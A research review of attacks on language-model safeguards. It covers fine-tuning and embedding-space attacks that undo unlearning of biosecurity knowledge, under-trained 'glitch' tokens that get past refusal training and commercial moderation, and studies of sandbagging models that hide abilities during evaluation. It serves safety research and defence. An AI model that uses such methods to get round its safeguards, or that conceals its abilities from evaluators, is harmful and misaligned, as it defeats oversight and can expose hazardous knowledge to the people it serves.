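The same attacks raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, by at most five points, so they did not teach it much biology. The much larger gains in the unlearned models are therefore more likely to reflect knowledge they had retained. Text attacks can also be misleading on their own. Against representation rerouting, they recovered two points, while tampering recovered forty.

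One method, tamper attack resistance, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks and seemed to resist, with only 36% accuracy under the best attack. But its models often struggled to write fluent text, which would itself limit what they reveal, and its unlearning score was 0.09.

Embedding perturbation was one of the six tampering attacks, so by itself it recovered at most the accuracy in the tampering column. The researchers limited the perturbation's size, which made the attack weaker than Schwinn and colleagues' unrestricted search. It was more useful as a warning sign, because models that were more vulnerable to it also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, with a p-value near zero. The researchers treat the p-value only as a rough guide, because many of the 65 models are successive versions from the same training run.

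The UK AI Security Institute supplied another text attack, which the researchers who ran the other experiments could not see. Correlations with this attack were weaker. They were still clear for removing the least important weights and for fine-tuning on unrelated text, but not for embedding perturbation. A soft prompt test may therefore help predict familiar kinds of text attack better than new ones.

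Fine-tuning was the most effective way to recover the knowledge. The researchers report that it undid the leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps, although their list of runs includes some with 25 or 50. A single step on harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So little training on harmless material is unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts.

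The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also needed far fewer passes through the model than the search for an embedding perturbation.

### Tests with text alone

Text attacks recover less knowledge than fine-tuning, but their successes can be easier to interpret. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with simple rewordings. When the questions were preceded by irrelevant filler text in another language, a model unlearned with ELM answered 57.3% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 66.5% for the same model without unlearning. The filler could not contain the answers, and nobody optimised it, so it could not plausibly have forced the model to produce them, which means ELM had suppressed the knowledge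 rather than removed it.

The other seven methods showed no comparable recovery. Jang, Hossain and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from a model's internal vectors. The probes found nothing useful in the RMU model, and the paper describes RMU's removal as robust. The fine-tuning results contradict that description. Knowledge can be present in the weights without showing up in the internal vectors that a particular question produces.

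Unlearning can look more thorough than it is when the model doesn't answer in the expected format. The RMU model gave one of the four letters only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were right. This may help explain why *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that worked examples or simple rephrasing could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

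Diamant and colleagues show that unlearning methods with similar standard scores can differ greatly in how well they withstand attacks. On ordinary biology questions, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 25.0% after unlearning with RMU and 26.1% after SimNPO, a method that trains the model to disprefer the unwanted answers. Under the strongest of three text attacks, the RMU model reached 28.1% and the SimNPO model 60.1%, not far below the original model's 69.1%.

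The strongest attack used gradients to find its text, so it required access to the weights. Two attacks that needed only normal access left both models performing at about chance.

RMU's resistance came with damage to the model's other knowledge. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 safe expert questions close to the forgotten subject. The original model answered all of them correctly, but after RMU it answered only 26% correctly. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge also fell from 60% to 40%. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that RMU removed only the targeted knowledge, because the model may have lost the ability to handle the subject at all.

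Unlearning can even reveal what it was meant to hide. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, studied methods that steer a model towards refusing questions about the forgotten facts. By sending text queries and looking for unusual refusals, they identified with 100% accuracy the people or companies the facts were about, and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions. They did not recover the answers, but a model that had never learned the facts should not respond differently to those names, so the unlearned models clearly fail to imitate one.

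### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger designed a fine-tuning test that avoids the problem of answer-forcing. They randomly divided a set of unlearned facts into five parts, retrained the model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. The facts were meant to be independent, so learning when one treaty was signed, for example, should not help the model date an unrelated earthquake. If the retrained model can recall the dates in the fifth part, they must have still been in the weights, and retraining must have reversed a general suppression of the unlearned facts.

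They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods they tried, including RMU. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 61.6%. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the recovery would still be 81%.

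To check that the retraining did not teach the answers, Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the remaining people never exceeded 31.2%. Schwinn and colleagues' experiments lacked this control, which matters because it is easy to wrongly assume that facts are independent. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors, its accuracy also rose on questions about the others, although the model predated TOFU and could not have been trained on any of them before. The questions must therefore contain patterns that reveal some of the answers.

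Deeb and Roger also taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning, then tried to remove them by unlearning. This time the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, about what a model that had never learned the birthdays might score. They suspect that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to remove. If so, TOFU makes unlearning look more effective than it is, because its facts are also learned by fine-tuning, while dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining.

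Results from other groups mostly agree. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) unlearned both biology and computer security, and found that fine-tuning on material from one subject brought back knowledge of the other. Biology texts contain few answers to questions about computer security, so this is hard to explain as new learning. Doshi and Stickland report that fine-tuning on unrelated data almost completely restored the lost performance, but in *Beyond Forgetting* it failed to recover the knowledge, possibly because the studies used different unlearning methods.

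### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack with good controls shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, but the knowledge may also remain after an attack fails, because another method or more effort might recover it. RMU, the clearest example, withstood simple rewording, internal probes and most text attacks, but a short fine-tuning run then recovered much of the knowledge it had supposedly removed.

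A failed search for a soft prompt is especially ambiguous because the search may be weak. Schwinn and Geisler more than tripled the success rate against a defended model just by improving the search. A search could also fail while the knowledge remains if the size of the vectors is restricted, the target is badly chosen or the model has trouble with the answer format.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of unlearning if the attack usually succeeds on models that still hold the knowledge. Suppose that, before the test, there is a 50% chance that a model still holds the knowledge, and that the attack never succeeds on a model without it. If the attack finds hidden knowledge 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If the attack finds it only 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 44%, which hardly justifies running the test.

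Researchers can estimate this success rate by building models in which they know the knowledge is hidden. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning to only the second half, so the layers that held the facts didn't change. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35% after unlearning and returned to 83% after retraining. Their retraining test therefore detects at least one kind of hidden knowledge. They warn that it could fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, since uncovering some facts would not help uncover the rest.

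Soft prompts need the same calibration. A researcher could run the same search on two models, one with deliberately hidden facts and one that never learned them. If the search recovered the facts only from the first, its failure on a newly unlearned model would be some evidence that the facts were gone. Chen and colleagues ran only the second half of this comparison, on a model that never learned the facts, and their attack succeeded on everything.

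Measurements inside the model may provide a warning with less computation. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) finds that the amount of knowledge left in a model's internal vectors correlates strongly with how well attacks work. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined 398 public unlearned models and found that internal traces of knowledge predict how quickly and fully a model recovers that knowledge under further training, though not which facts return.

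The same study also trained models to score well on its own measurement. The measurement then detected less of the models' knowledge, but an attack recovered more of it than before. The same could happen if developers train models to pass a particular soft prompt test, and passing would then no longer be evidence that the knowledge was gone.

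## What odd tokens and soft prompts reveal about a model

Developers rarely publish what data they trained a model on, and some don't say which earlier model they built it from. Under-trained tokens can give clues to both, because a model's embeddings for them and its responses to them depend on details of training that are hard to see in ordinary use. Soft prompts can recover text that a model has memorised, and might also reveal abilities it does not show in tests.

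### From embedding length to training data

Under-trained tokens can also be evidence about a model's training data. If a string has its own token but an unusually short input embedding, it was probably common in the text used to train the tokenizer and rare in the text used to train the model. If the string is typical of one kind of page, such as a Reddit counting forum, the developers may have left pages of that kind out of the model's training data.

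This inference can go wrong because leftover fragments such as " TheNitrome" look rare even if the longer string containing them is common. The relation between embedding length and token frequency also depends on weight decay, so Land and Bartolo's check on OLMo doesn't show how to convert lengths into counts for another model.

### Spam phrases in OpenAI's models

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) applied this reasoning to OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Their model card describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge.

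Finke measured the length of every row in the embedding matrix. About 936 rows, or 0.5% of the vocabulary, have a length of around 2, while the longest exceed 200. Nearly all the short rows belong to reserved special tokens or to single bytes, most of which never appear in valid text. These tokens should be unused, so short length does identify unused tokens. The result also suggests that almost every row for real text received some training.

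Finke attributes the short rows to weight decay. A commenter objected that this assumes untied embeddings and a particular kind of decay. OpenAI's parameter counts include two separate matrices, so the embeddings are untied. The kind of decay matters little for identifying unused tokens, because a row that started short and never changed would also be short. Each row has 2,880 numbers, so a length of 2 corresponds to random starting values with a standard deviation of 2/√2,880, or about 0.037, which is plausible without any decay.

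Decay matters more for Finke's suggestion that one could infer the number of training steps from the short rows. Suppose the starting values had a standard deviation of σ and decay then multiplied them by c. In d dimensions, the lengths average about cσ√d and have a standard deviation of about cσ/√2. Both depend on c and σ only through their product, so one cannot separate the amount of decay from the starting scale using the lengths alone.

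The long rows are harder to explain. Among tokens with non-ASCII characters, many of the longest rows belong to Chinese phrases typical of gambling and adult websites. Finke asked five OpenAI models, including the closed GPT-5, to translate 50 Chinese tokens with long rows and name the language of each. OpenAI's models since GPT-4o share a tokenizer, so Finke could use the open model's embeddings to find test strings for the closed one. Each model had four attempts per token, and GPT-5 failed all four for about two-fifths of the tokens. Anthropic's Claude 4 answered correctly every time.

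A token's embedding row can therefore be long even if the model has learned little about the token. This may be partly because common optimisers scale each update relative to the size of recent gradients, so a few occurrences can move a rare token's row a long way.

A correct translation is better evidence that the token occurred in training, because the model cannot work out the meaning from the characters. It could still sometimes be right by guessing that an unfamiliar Chinese token is a gambling advertisement. Scoring each answer against the translation of a different token on the list would show how often such guesses are marked correct.

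The inference from a phrase to its source is much weaker. Finke concludes that OpenAI trained the models on phrases from adult websites, but the same phrases appear on the code-sharing site GitHub, in spam and in lists of strings to block. Models tended to recognise a token more often when it had more search hits on GitHub (rank correlation 0.448). Finke calls this weak evidence that GitHub was a source, because a string with many hits there may be common everywhere. Comparing phrases that are equally frequent on the web but differ in frequency on GitHub would help separate the two explanations.

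### Matching a model to its base

Odd tokens can also reveal how models are related. The 2023 forum post *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct* tried to identify which base models OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, producing its instruct models. An untrained token's vector depends largely on its random starting values, and fine-tuning rarely changes it. An instruct model should therefore respond to the token much as its base model does, and differently from models with other starting values.

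The post's author asked each instruct model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" and noted a token that the model strongly favoured in its reply. The author then compared the probabilities that five base models assigned to that token.

| Instruct model | Its probability for the favoured token | Highest base model | Second-highest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 24.4% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
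| text-babbage-001 | 65.2% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | 11.9% | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.037% |
| text-davinci-003 | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.057% |
| text-davinci-001 | 67.2% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 22.8% | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% |

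The author counted the first five as matches and the last two as failures. The matches for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are the most convincing, because code-davinci-002 was already known to be their base model and its probabilities are hundreds of times higher than the next highest. For ada, the highest probability is only about 1.5 times the second highest. The author also worded the prompts differently for different models, and so could have chosen wordings that worked.

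Similar training data could produce similar responses without a shared starting point. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that models can be told apart even when their training data are identical, but this does not establish that starting values caused the matches here. Researchers could test that by training models that share data, starting values, both or neither, then fine-tuning them and matching them blind. The set should include models with no relatives, to measure false matches. One commenter on the post asked for a similar test, in which the correct matches are known and the rates of false and missed matches are reported.

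The post also describes a more ambitious plan to recognise early in training whether a model is learning to generalise in a dangerous way, and to stop the run if it is. Another commenter objected that the odd tokens distinguish models by differences in their starting values, which may be meaningless. A useful warning system would have to ignore those differences and detect the ones that affect a model's aims.

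### Under-trained tokens as ownership marks

*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a fingerprint on purpose. The developer fine-tunes a model to answer one secret sequence of under-trained tokens with another. If a suspicious service later gives the same answer to that sequence, its operator has probably copied the model. Because these tokens are rare, the fingerprint should not disturb normal use, and later fine-tuning should not erase it.

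The method worked in all four models that Cai and colleagues tried, each with about 7 billion parameters. They then gave each marked model 500 random token sequences. The secret answer never appeared in AmberChat or Gemma, but it appeared for 2.8% of the sequences in Vicuna and 5.6% in Llama 2. When they built the mark from randomly chosen tokens instead, 92.6% of the sequences produced the secret answer in Llama 2.

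These figures measure accidental activation of marked models. They do not cover false accusations against unmarked ones, but an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce a particular series of rare tokens by chance. A more realistic problem is that someone could mark a copy of another developer's open model and then claim to own its descendants. Developers could help settle who was first by depositing the mark and the model with a third party before release. Testing earlier relatives of the model would show whether they already carried the mark.

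Accidental activation also makes the mark easier to discover. If 5.6% of random sequences activate it, an outsider would need to try about 18 on average to see the answer, and could then train the model not to give it. The random sequences tested came from the whole vocabulary, so most of their tokens were ordinary, and sequences made only of under-trained tokens might activate the mark more often. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method could search for the mark more easily.

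In Llama 2, the mark survived fine-tuning on each of four datasets of mathematics, instructions, chat logs and multilingual text. Cai and colleagues report that it also survived in Vicuna and AmberChat, but give no result for Gemma. Such datasets contain few under-trained tokens, so fine-tuning on them does not test whether the mark can be removed deliberately. GlitchPatch would probably disable the mark because it replaces under-trained tokens.

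*TRAP* (2024) presents a way to identify a model without altering it first. The method finds a text suffix that makes the target model give a chosen answer, while other models answer at random. After a single exchange, it detected the target over 95% of the time, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. An ownership claim based on under-trained tokens would need tests on unmarked models that show a similar false positive rate.

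### Recovering memorised text

Soft prompts can make a model reproduce passages it has memorised. In *CoSPED*, Yang, Fok and Thing (2026) tested this on GPT-Neo with passages from the Pile, the public dataset it was trained on. They searched for one soft prompt that made the model continue many passages word for word, then tested that prompt on other passages. A continuation counted only if all 50 tokens were correct.

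Given 50 tokens of the original text, GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 45.0% of the passages without a soft prompt and 65.2% with one. Part of the gain probably came from choosing among several outputs. In a separate comparison with a simpler soft prompt, the rate was 58.7% when the model always took the most probable token and 64.2% when the method chose among several outputs. Giving the model more of the original text helped more than either the soft prompt or the choice among outputs. On a second set of passages, the rate rose from 64.5% to 95.1% when the model received 150 tokens instead of 50.

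The search did not use the test passages, so it is unlikely to have forced the answers. Predictable text is a bigger concern. Yang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a standard software licence, which a model could complete after seeing other copies. The search and test passages might also contain near-duplicates of each other. To rule this out, researchers could remove the duplicates and repeat the search on a model trained without the test passages. Any continuations that model still produced would not be evidence of memorising those passages. The passages also come from a benchmark for extraction attacks, so 65.2% is not an estimate for training data in general.

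Pythia 1.4B's best result for a 50-token opening was lower, at about 52%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's design, but they give no result for Pythia without a soft prompt. The benchmark also stores its passages as GPT-2 tokens, so differences in tokenization might also contribute.

The proposed defence edits the model's weights to make the first token of each memorised continuation less likely. In GPT-Neo, this lowered 50-token recovery from 63.9% to zero and five-token matches from 85.2% to 1.6%. Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word fell only from 27.7% to 26.0%. However, the edit may only block the start of each passage and leave the rest in the weights. Starting the recovery test one token later would check this. A developer would also have to know in advance which passages to protect.

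### Soft prompts and hidden capabilities

A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities during an evaluation. To study this, researchers build password-locked models, which perform badly on some tasks unless the prompt contains a password. The password lets them check that the ability is still there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully recovered the hidden ability. Recovery was less reliable without such demonstrations.

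In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team try to identify the sandbaggers. Ordinary prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Even with fine-tuning, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

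Editing a model's activations can recover capabilities that the model hides as well as fine-tuning does. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, set selected activations to the values they have when the model answers honestly. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost performance. But they got those values by running the models with the password, which an outside auditor would not normally have. The edits also failed on a model that had undergone representation rerouting.

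There seems to be no comparable test of soft prompts on password-locked models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares methods including prompting, added noise and several kinds of fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses worked examples, supplied openings and fine-tuning as baselines. Neither list includes soft prompts.

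A soft prompt that unlocks such a model must exist, because the embeddings of the password would work, but finding it or an equivalent without the password is difficult. Le and colleagues found that accuracy in one model stayed low until their edit had moved the internal values about 61% of the way to the honest state, and then rose sharply. If the probabilities of correct answers are equally flat below this threshold, gradients would do little to guide a search. A model that has lost an ability through unlearning has no password, so a soft prompt that restores the ability may not exist.

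The nearest existing work is by Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, who measures how accessible an ability is by the number of vectors needed to elicit it:

C = min{n : L(n) ≤ T},

where L(n) is the model's loss on a task with n optimised vectors and T is the loss that counts as success. With T = 1, a single vector is enough to make the 410-million-parameter Pythia repeat a one-token string. The 70-million-parameter version needs more than one but at most four. To predict chess moves at the same threshold, it needs more than 256. Even then, the models struggle to produce legal moves, so the lower loss probably reflects better formatting rather than hidden skill at chess.

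Nordby also used soft prompts to make a chat model predict ordinary text like its base model again. Before prompting, the chat model's loss was 0.0245 higher than the base model's. With 64 vectors for each model, the difference fell by about two-thirds, to 0.0087. The prompted chat model was still far more likely to produce dialogue. Limited computing power stopped most of the searches before they converged, so some of the vector counts may be too high.

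Using soft prompts to find a model's hidden abilities assumes that the prompts cannot add new ones, which theory does not guarantee. Genewein and colleagues tested soft prompts on small networks that predict coin flips. The prompts made even untrained networks predict well, so good predictions under a soft prompt do not prove that the network learned the skill in training. But soft prompts could not fully adapt a network trained on coins of every bias to a mixture of two particular coins, although fine-tuning could. To predict that mixture well, the network has to keep both possibilities open until the flips show which coin it is facing, and a prompt tends to commit it to a single bias.

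An audit with soft prompts should run the same search on the suspected model and three comparison models: a benign model with similar scores, a model that never learned the skill, and an untrained network with the same design. All test questions should be new. If only the suspected model improves, hidden ability is the best explanation. If the benign model improves as much, the soft prompt may only be making the task clearer.

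Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) report in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* that translating each vector of a soft prompt into vocabulary tokens can produce arbitrary text even when the prompt works well. An auditor could therefore show that a soft prompt unlocks an ability and still not know which ordinary words would do the same.

### What an outside auditor can do

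The table compares three levels of access. A server that lets users choose token IDs may also return output probabilities, but the two permissions are separate.

| Access | Odd tokens | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rank the whole vocabulary by embedding and compare the rows with those of related models | Search for memorised text or hidden abilities |
| Token IDs, without weights | Test every entry, including those that no text produces | None, unless the server also accepts vectors |
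| Text only | Test strings that the tokenizer turns into the intended tokens, and check known fingerprints | None |

Output probabilities make it cheap to search for odd tokens, even without the weights. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) used OpenAI's API to search GPT-4's vocabulary for tokens that produced low-confidence answers. It found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies for $24.39. The 2023 matching of smaller models also depended on probabilities, because the models' replies varied too much to compare by eye.

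An auditor with only text access can still ask a model to repeat or translate a string, but has to know how the tokenizer splits it. A related open-weight model can help with this, as gpt-oss did for GPT-5. A normal reply is weak evidence, because the operator may have patched the token or put a filter in front of the model. An auditor with the weights avoids that problem but may still lack the training data and comparison models needed to interpret the results. Often only the developer can supply these.

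## What both weaknesses mean for releasing weights

Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which a release raises the risk to society above what existing models and other technologies already pose. By the same comparison, a new attack adds risk only if it lets someone do something that existing attacks do not, or do it more easily. Anyone who has downloaded a model can already fine-tune its safeguards away, so under-trained tokens and embedding-space inputs may add little risk.

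### Does fine-tuning make the other attacks redundant?

The argument's premises are that the attackers hold the weights, that they can fine-tune as easily as they can use the other attacks, and that fine-tuning gets them at least as much as those attacks do.

Good evidence supports the last premise. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of 65 unlearned models, and it undid the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of tampering with models and found that embedding-space inputs made models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only mildly more harmful, while harmful fine-tuning had a much larger effect.

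Fine-tuning is also cheap. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most attackers don't have to do it themselves. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides potential attackers into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

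The argument is therefore largely right about refusal training in a model that someone runs privately, where a soft prompt offers little that a stripped copy does not. The largest models are a partial exception, because fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Schwinn and colleagues found that a soft prompt needed less memory than fine-tuning, which might help someone whose hardware can barely run the model. But this advantage disappears once someone else publishes a stripped copy.

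The weakest premise is that attackers hold the weights. Many people use open models through a company that hosts them and accepts only text. They can't fine-tune the company's copy, but they can type an under-trained token into it. They don't have to find the token themselves, because anyone with the public weights can search the vocabulary and post a list. The list should work on any hosted copy that keeps the original tokenizer and weights, unless the host has added a repair. Tang and colleagues' average of 23.4% unsafe responses gives some idea of the danger, although some of those responses may be to requests the models would have answered anyway. The added risk is greatest for a model too large for most people to run and that no company offers without safeguards.

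Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also use open models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to search because their providers monitor use. Finke similarly used the embeddings of gpt-oss, without harmful intent, to find strings that GPT-5 could not translate.

Guard models have their own vocabularies, so an odd token may disrupt the guard as well as the model it protects. Tang and colleagues reported that glitch tokens got past commercial moderation systems. The risk should be highest if the guard and the chat model come from the same family and share under-trained tokens. Suppose that adding a token gets 23% of harmful requests past a model's refusal training, and that a guard misses 10% of harmful requests with that token. If the two fail independently, 2.3% get through both. If the guard tends to fail on the same requests as the model, up to 10%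 do. A guard with a different tokenizer and different training data may therefore add more protection than a guard from the model's own family with the same error rate.

Better defences against fine-tuning would also make attacks through the input more useful. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, trained eight models to give fluent but wrong answers if someone edits the weights to remove refusal. After this edit, 51 to 90% of the answers to hazardous requests from the seven models that met the study's criteria contained an error that a judge considered serious enough to make the procedure fail. By design, this defence does nothing against prompts that get past the unedited model's refusals. A soft prompt also leaves the weights unedited, so it might obtain correct answers where weight editing would not, although nobody seems to have tested this. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight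 LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built against fine-tuning were also vulnerable to simpler attacks.

An attack that adds no risk can still be useful to developers as a test, especially if it takes little computation. Searching for under-trained tokens takes little computation, but searching for embedding-space inputs can take far more than fine-tuning.

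### What each safeguard relies on

Safeguards differ in what an attacker has to overcome. Refusal training and unlearning act on a model that has already learned harmful knowledge, and tamper-resistant training tries to make such a model hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Filtering the pretraining data keeps the model from learning that knowledge, and external filters work only if somebody runs them as a separate program. The table compares the evidence for each.

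| Safeguard | Embedding-space inputs | Under-trained tokens | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Overcome it in small models if the vectors have no size limit | Unsafe answers to 17–31% of requests in three models, without a baseline | Overcomes it easily |
| Unlearning | Recover some answers, but often without adequate controls | Apparently untested | Often recovers much of the knowledge within a few steps |
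| Tamper-resistant training | Recover little knowledge, but the models write poorly | Apparently untested | Slowed in the developers' tests, much less in later ones |
| Filtered pretraining data | Raise multiple-choice scores, but not scores on a harder test | Apparently untested | Recovers little within 10,000 steps |
| External filters | Leave a prompt filter nothing to read, but an answer filter still works | Reported to get past commercial systems | Unnecessary, since a holder of the weights can switch the filter off |

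The lack of research on whether under-trained tokens can undo unlearning deserves attention. Jang, Hossain and colleagues undid one unlearning method just by adding irrelevant filler text to prompts. An under-trained token might have the same effect, because it also makes a prompt look unusual. Researchers could easily test this by adding under-trained tokens to the questions they already use.

### Tamper-resistant training

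The best-known method of this kind is tampering attack resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed to protect a model against fine-tuning. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each training step, they simulate a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measure how much the attack achieved, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Let θ be the weights and attack(θ) the weights after the simulated attack. TAR looks for the θ that minimises

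λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over different attacks, L_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe, and L_retain is low if the unattacked model keeps its other abilities. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a whole fine-tuning run takes a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by measuring the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones. Suppose a model had a single weight of 2.0 and the simulated attack moved it to 2.5. If the gradient of L_TR at 2.5 is −3 and the step size is 0.1, TAR changes the original weight from 2.0 to 2.3. It then discards the attacked copy and simulates a new attack from 2.3.

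The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to maximize the attacker's own training loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. To remove hazardous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in hazardous text. This eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

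They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which they had not used in training. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, with the unlearning method RMU for comparison. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Other subjects, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
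| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resisted attacks much better than RMU, but it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The figures after attacks are also averages, while a real attacker would keep the best result. Some attacks succeeded, particularly ones that trained only a small set of added weights.

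TAR gave a smaller gain when it was used to protect refusals, and it made the model worse at conversation. After fine-tuning, text attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, TAR had lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found that a publicly released TAR model scored about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original model. About 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because the method takes a lot of compute and earlier studies had found that it made models much less fluent.

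Tamirisa and colleagues did not train TAR to resist attacks through the input and excluded such attacks from their threat model. In the study of 65 unlearned models, embedding perturbations recovered little from the TAR models, but the models' poor fluency may explain why. A fairer test would compare a TAR model with an equally impaired model that still has the knowledge. If the same search recovered the knowledge only from the second model, TAR would explain the difference.

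### Filtering the pretraining data

Soft prompts and fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. To test how well leaving such knowledge out of training works, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it.

Their filter first searched each document for terms that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 specialist papers. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The strictest version removed the rest, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

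The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly defeated representation rerouting. The full attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, so the computing power needed would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to obtain, since the benchmark and datasets they used cost over $200,000 to make.

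O'Brien and colleagues also optimised changes to the models' internal vectors at several depths, starting at or near the embeddings. This is the closest available test of filtering against embedding-space inputs. They optimised each change over 32 questions that were not in the test, which makes answer-forcing unlikely. The changes were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but not when the model had to score each possible answer without seeing the others. They suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. This is plausible, because choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but some cues may have remained.

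The TAR experiments used questions from the same benchmark. Picking the longest answer cannot by itself explain RMU's 64.9% after fine-tuning, but it could raise a model's score from 25% to 45% without the model regaining any biological knowledge. Researchers who use soft prompts to test unlearning should therefore also score the answers a model gives without seeing the options.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding representation rerouting made the models resist this too, but not when an attacker also fine-tuned them. A soft prompt could also deliver the passage, but the attacker would need the passage to create the soft prompt, and so would already have the information.

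Filtering training data seems to work for detailed knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained with it. They suggest that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request, so removing examples has little effect. Casper and colleagues mention an ineffective attempt to filter data for gpt-oss, which suggests that the result depends on how the filtering is done. A developer who filters the data would still need refusal training, which would still have the weaknesses described earlier.

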